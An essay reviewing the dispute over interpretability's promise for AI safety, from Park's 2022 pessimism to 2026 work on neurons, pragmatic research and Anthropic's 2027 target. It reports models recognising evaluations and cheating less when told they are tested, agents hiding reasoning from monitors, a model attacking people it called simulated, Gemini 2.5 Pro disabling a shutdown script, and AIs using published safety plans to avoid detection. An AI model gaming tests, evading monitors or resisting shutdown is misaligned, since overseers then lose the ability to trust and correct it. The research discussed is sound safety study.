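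Park answered that he would be much more optimistic about interpretability if the AI really had no prior knowledge of the plans. He proposed keeping interpretability plans off the internet, filtering them out of training data, and preventing an AI from inspecting its own internals. He had been campaigning for these measures, but many safety researchers opposed keeping the plans off the internet.

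Park argued for secrecy because developers train models on as much text as they can get. If researchers publish the warning signs that would lead them to shut a model down, a later model may have read the list and could avoid showing those signs. Park compared this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces a move in advance will lose to a competent opponent. In chess, by contrast, the best strategy works even against someone who knows it. In December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, Park pointed out in *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet* that a system far short of AGI could already discuss published safety plans and their weaknesses. The post's score on LessWrong fell to −15. Without disputing that an AI could read the plans, critics doubted that secrecy would do more good than harm, since open discussion is how safety researchers coordinate and how many of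 them, including Park, found the field.

One critic also argued that keeping safety plans secret would rarely make a difference, because secrecy matters only if an AI is misaligned, can do serious damage with the plans, and could not do similar damage without them. The critic thought an AI clever enough to use safety research against its overseers would hardly need it. Park replied that the range of AIs that meet these conditions could be wide if capabilities grow slowly, because there would then be a long period in which knowing the plans could determine whether an AI is able to do serious damage.

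The critic's argument is convincing about catastrophes but weaker about measurement. A model needs much less ability to recognise a test and behave well during it than to defeat its overseers. A model can also notice a behavioural test more easily than a probe, because it receives the test as input but not the probe. If Park's worry about informed models is sound, it counts at least as much against behavioural testing, the method he preferred.

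### Models that recognise tests

By late 2026, models commonly recognised when they were being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour were weakening. Some were weakening faster than expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

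The 96% figure shows that the model considered the possibility of a test, not that it concluded there was one or behaved better because of it. Evaluation awareness undermines a test only if it changes what the model does. A model that raised the possibility just as often in ordinary use couldn't rely on it to tell tests from ordinary use.

There is some early evidence that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and "very tentative" experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%.

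The author picked the line because it seemed the most telling of several from earlier work, and tried it in only one environment. The line may also have reminded the model to behave, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Still, on a wider set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on average, against roughly 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it cheated too. If the pattern holds up, a developer could face a mild form of Erik's problem, seeing a large improvement on tests designed to catch cheating without a matching improvement elsewhere.

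Asking the model or reading its reasoning may not resolve the matter. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

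Their work shows that behavioural testing can reveal a lot, including a conflict between a model's actions and its statements. But it doesn't establish which of the two statements, if either, matched what the model internally represented as true. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and it arises here even though people can run the model as often as they like.

Anthropic has used interpretability to look for evaluation awareness directly. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes the model's tests, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits. A judge model then scored the internal evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts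 reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the system card contains almost nothing about whether, and how much, the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

In 2022 Erik imagined researchers finding a computation that seemed to check whether an AI was still in a training sandbox. When they altered the computation's result, the AI would start to behave very differently, for example by trying to scam simulated people. Erik considered this scenario unrealistically optimistic but said Park's argument didn't rule it out. The audit scores correspond to the first part of the scenario. They suggest that researchers can extract a coarse-grained fact about a very large model from its internals, which Park thought would take extreme luck to do quickly. However, a judge inferred the link between awareness and choice in those scores from the evidence,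 and peralice's experiment changed the prompt rather than anything inside the model.

The rest of Erik's picture requires an intervention. In system cards since 2025, developers have reported experiments that suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. If the model behaves worse without them, its good behaviour in the original test was partly a response to being tested. Before concluding this, researchers would have to check that an equally large but unrelated change to the activations doesn't have the same effect, since Park had warned Beren that targeted edits would have unforeseen side effects. If behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be consistent or the tool may have missed some of the ways it represents a test.

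## How the dispute over interpretability's promise developed

Park and his critics came closest to agreement about the pace of research. In the comments under *The limited upside of interpretability*, Beren defended neuroscience as a field that steadily accumulates knowledge, but granted that its pace was probably too slow for alignment if AGI was coming soon. Park agreed, and said his main point had been that research on AGI-scale models would not move fast enough. He also told Esben that AI capabilities were advancing much faster than interpretability. Esben did not object to an argument about speed, but noted that the post had made a different argument.

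They still disagreed about how fast interpretability would progress. Beren's concession was about brains, and he believed experiments on neural networks were orders of magnitude faster than experiments on brains. Erik accepted that mechanistic interpretability might prove intractable in the near future, and counted the difficulty of understanding the brain as some evidence for that. This left the empirical question of whether researchers would learn to interpret neural networks before the networks became dangerous. Much of the later debate is about that question, although few participants mention irreducibility.

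### Remmelt's stronger claim

In December 2022, Remmelt, who had defended Park in the comments, published *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety*, an edited exchange of messages with a friend. Its argument also relies on feedback between an AI and the rest of the world.

Remmelt added an argument about selection, which came from a researcher called Forrest. Some components of AI systems will happen to affect the world in ways that help them persist and multiply, so they will become more common over time, whatever goals the developers intended. Remmelt expects this to eventually be lethal to humans. In this argument, interpretability can't detect the process because a component contains no record of the interactions that led to its survival.

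Remmelt called Park's post "excellent" but thought irreducibility was the wrong concept, because a computer can still run an irreducible process. Remmelt thinks an ecosystem is "uncomputable", because noise and chaotic feedback prevent anyone from scanning its parts and simulating it faithfully. This is a different reason for pessimism from Park's, and Remmelt's conclusion is much stronger. Park had said a fine-grained understanding might be possible with enough time, while Remmelt thinks even unlimited time would not make AGI safe. Remmelt also expects observation from outside to fail, which would rule out Park's preferred method. In reply, Park strongly agreed about mechanistic interpretability but did not mention either difference.

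This argument depends less on uncomputability than on selection. Remmelt accepts that people can predict some long-run outcomes of an uncomputable ecosystem, and has to, because the essay predicts human extinction. But if people can make a confident broad prediction about AI and the entire world together, uncomputability can't stop them from making broad predictions about a network. The argument about selection therefore has to succeed without support from uncomputability, and the essay only outlines it.

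Much of the recorded influence of Park's post also comes from Remmelt's writing. LessWrong lists one article and six comments that link to the post. The article appeared on both forums in September 2025, and the comments date from 2022 and 2023. Most of the links come from Park's own comments or from Remmelt. They are not evidence that Park caused the scepticism that followed, and the later critics had their own reasons.

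### What would interpretability achieve?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) asked what the research was supposed to achieve and whether other work would achieve it better. The essay began as a critique of Nanda's list of 19 arguments for the field, and its author deliberately overstated some claims to start a discussion. Charbel-Raphaël wanted more work on preventing deception and on coordination between AI developers. Park would have agreed that too much effort was going into interpretability, but he had argued mainly that the research was hard.

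Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses, he argued, and nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. An unnamed commenter had told Park much the same thing. Charbel-Raphaël answered that Ngo's argument could be used to defend any research direction, and that the only way to choose between them is to examine their particular merits and difficulties. Ngo's point explains why a field can be worthwhile before anyone has found a use for it, but it applies to all basic research, so it is no guide to how many people should work on interpretability. Ngo conceded that the field was probably getting too many junior researchers.

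Other commenters returned to tractability. One, who had worked on the theory of circuits, made an argument close to Park's, that writing down what a general circuit does takes exponential time. A circuit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, which is over a billion when n is 30. As with irreducibility, the difficulty of the general case is weak evidence of how hard it is to understand the particular networks that training produces.

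Another commenter objected on more practical grounds that when researchers replaced parts of a model with their explanations of those parts, the model usually performed worse than a far smaller one, even though the researchers had picked favourable parts. This is better evidence for Park's view than an analogy with ecology, because researchers can repeat the measurement and see whether the result improves. In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël was more optimistic about feasibility, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still thought the essay was right about priorities.

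### A race, and doubts about winning it

In April 2025, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Park had raised the same concern about pace, but Amodei's answer was to put more people and money into the research. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI".

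Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, it might arrive years before interpretability could provide an MRI for AI. He therefore wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. In a footnote, Amodei listed cellular automata, economies and human evolution among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Park had used similar examples to argue that studying the details was unlikely to be worth the effort, whereas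 Amodei thought every advance would help to some degree.

Nanda, who by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In 2022 he had been optimistic about reading deception from a model's activations, but he now thought his argument had held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against, and failing to find deception does not show it is absent. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but wasn't sure.

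He concluded that no current line of research would make safeguards highly reliable against superintelligence, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wanted interpretability as one layer among several. An inaccurate tool can be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the other tools. For example, suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 50%. If the two fail independently, only 10% get past both, but if the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still do.

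Nanda agreed with Park that interpretability would not provide a reliable safety plan, but did not agree that testing was therefore more promising. He took this view partly because he doubted that anyone can be very confident about a complex system in unpredictable situations. This is close to Park's starting point, but Nanda applied the doubt equally to behavioural testing. He was also unsure what would happen if large numbers of AGIs did the research, a possibility that makes any forecast of its pace unreliable.

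### The argument from complexity returns

The critique closest to Park's is Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that the separate parts do not show. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one of two adjacent parking spaces.

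They add an argument about compression that Park did not make. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. A summary can cover the common patterns, but it will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

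The argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a short answer to one question, because such an answer doesn't have to reproduce the model. For example, the cellular automaton Rule 146 looks random in detail but has a simple summary. The worry about rare cases is harder to dismiss, since a safety researcher needs an answer that covers them. But that worry also applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. This method looks for broad patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, and those patterns are also summaries.

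Hendrycks and Hiscott share Park's distrust of fine detail but reject his pessimism about internal data. Park wanted coarse-grained models such as game theory, which predict behaviour from outside, whereas they look for coarse-grained patterns inside the network.

They also rely on the field's record, which gives them firmer evidence than Park had from ecology. Researchers found that some saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that influence a model, barely changed when they randomised layers of the model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation became less accurate when they slightly changed the task's format. The Chinchilla result fits Park's prediction that explanations would fail in new conditions. Still, past failures can't show that later methods will fail.

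*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, August 2025) responded to several kinds of critics. Some thought complex models were bound to defy explanation. Potts replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to explain. This doesn't answer Park's argument, because cellular automata are also closed, deterministic and built by people, and some of them are irreducible. A model in use isn't closed either. Beren's point that experiments on networks are quick and exact is a better reason for optimism.

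Potts, who defended the field, acknowledged that interpretability still lacked a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the fix did not depend on any discovery about its internals. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should rely first on a huge amount of adversarial testing, the method Park preferred. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests would eventually start to fail.

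### Pragmatic and ambitious research

By late 2025 the field had divided over whether to aim for a full understanding of how a network works, called ambitious interpretability, or for solutions to particular safety problems, called pragmatic interpretability. Supporters of the pragmatic approach judge a method by how much it measurably helps. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that year, Nanda said that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. Around the start of December, his team published its reasons for changing course (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

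In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team called its own and others' progress towards reverse-engineering networks disappointing. Sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with an error that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one component, others often compensated, which obscured the first one's role. The newest models also reasoned at length and used tools over many steps, so there was far more computation to explain.

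The team now picks a task that stands in for a real safety problem and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished them, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

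That investigation supports Park's view that running a model is often the most efficient way to learn about it. Another of the team's examples favours interpretability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests until researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. The rate then rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team therefore accepts that full understanding may be out of reach, but disagrees that interpretability is of little use without it.

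Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main argument is that future AI will differ from present models, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if people understand why it works. Gao adds that this understanding makes people more likely to get a warning if the method fails. Park had argued almost the reverse, that explanations based on internals would probably fail in new conditions.

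As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent work with a 2022 circuit for a simple language task. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it did so in new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but reports that every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao thinks a reasonable next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

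A commenter objected that full understanding is probably impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind and a hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an explanation. The commenter asked how the ambitious programme would differ from the pragmatic one if researchers settled for good but incomplete explanations. Another commenter supported Gao because developers who use a simple detector to correct a model may train it to evade the detector. This commenter considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Park objected that nobody would have ten years.

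The 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection to the compromise. It argues that if interpretability has to compete on the same tasks with methods that require fewer resources, only the research that performs best will survive, even if it explains nothing. This is a real risk for basic science, but the DeepMind team had partly anticipated it. Some of the team's tasks test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. And if one of the competing methods solves a safety problem with fewer resources, the people who needed it solved lose nothing.

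### A return to single neurons

The dispute over fine-grained research changed unexpectedly in October 2026. Researchers had long believed that most neurons could not usefully be studied individually, because one neuron might respond to both cats and cars. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Much of the field had therefore given up on studying individual neurons and used tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

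Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was largely a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find the original examples, which he now thinks the field misread. When he retrained an old image model with modern improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often developed in small, sensible steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

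Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. A 2023 project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

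Independent work at Anthropic supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a small Llama model contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, so two uses that look unrelated share the same output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, since a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

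These findings are evidence against Park's expectation that fine-grained work would yield very little in a short time. They are more striking because Esben had defended interpretability in 2022 by saying that it didn't need to work at the level of neurons. But identifying what a neuron does is easier than ruling out deception, which is the other half of the problem Hubinger described.

Size remains an obstacle too. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In the model they tested, they could switch off about 92% of the relevant neurons at each token (a word or part of one) while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family,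 the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so there is more to explain in the larger models.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the Goodfire results but measured them against the field's original purpose, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations and in future models. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on familiar text may not do so elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott had cited a case of this from 2021, in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to follow a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset.

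Other experts were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Potts called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since someone could know what almost every part of a machine does and still be unable to explain how the parts together produce its behavior.

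### AI agents and the 2027 target

Park's forecast about pace would look less plausible if AI could do the research, and AI agents now do some of it. The DeepMind team counts agent-run investigations among the field's successes. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose some of the neurons they tested. This work suits agents because it consists of a vast number of small, similar experiments.

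None of this measures how much faster the field is moving. AI agents also may not change whether interpretability wins Amodei's race, because they can speed up the development of new models as well. Nanda warned in 2025 that relying on language models for the work would add another source of error. The strongest reason for optimism is that agents could examine millions of components that people would never have time to read, which was impractical when Park wrote.

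The evidence at the end of 2026 falls well short of Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had modified. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and harmful text is much easier to detect than a concealed goal. It would also be hard to know whether Anthropic had succeeded. Researchers can hide ten problems in a test model and count how many an auditor finds, but nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model. Amodei's longer-term prediction, an "MRI for AI", cannot be judged until between 2030 and 2035.
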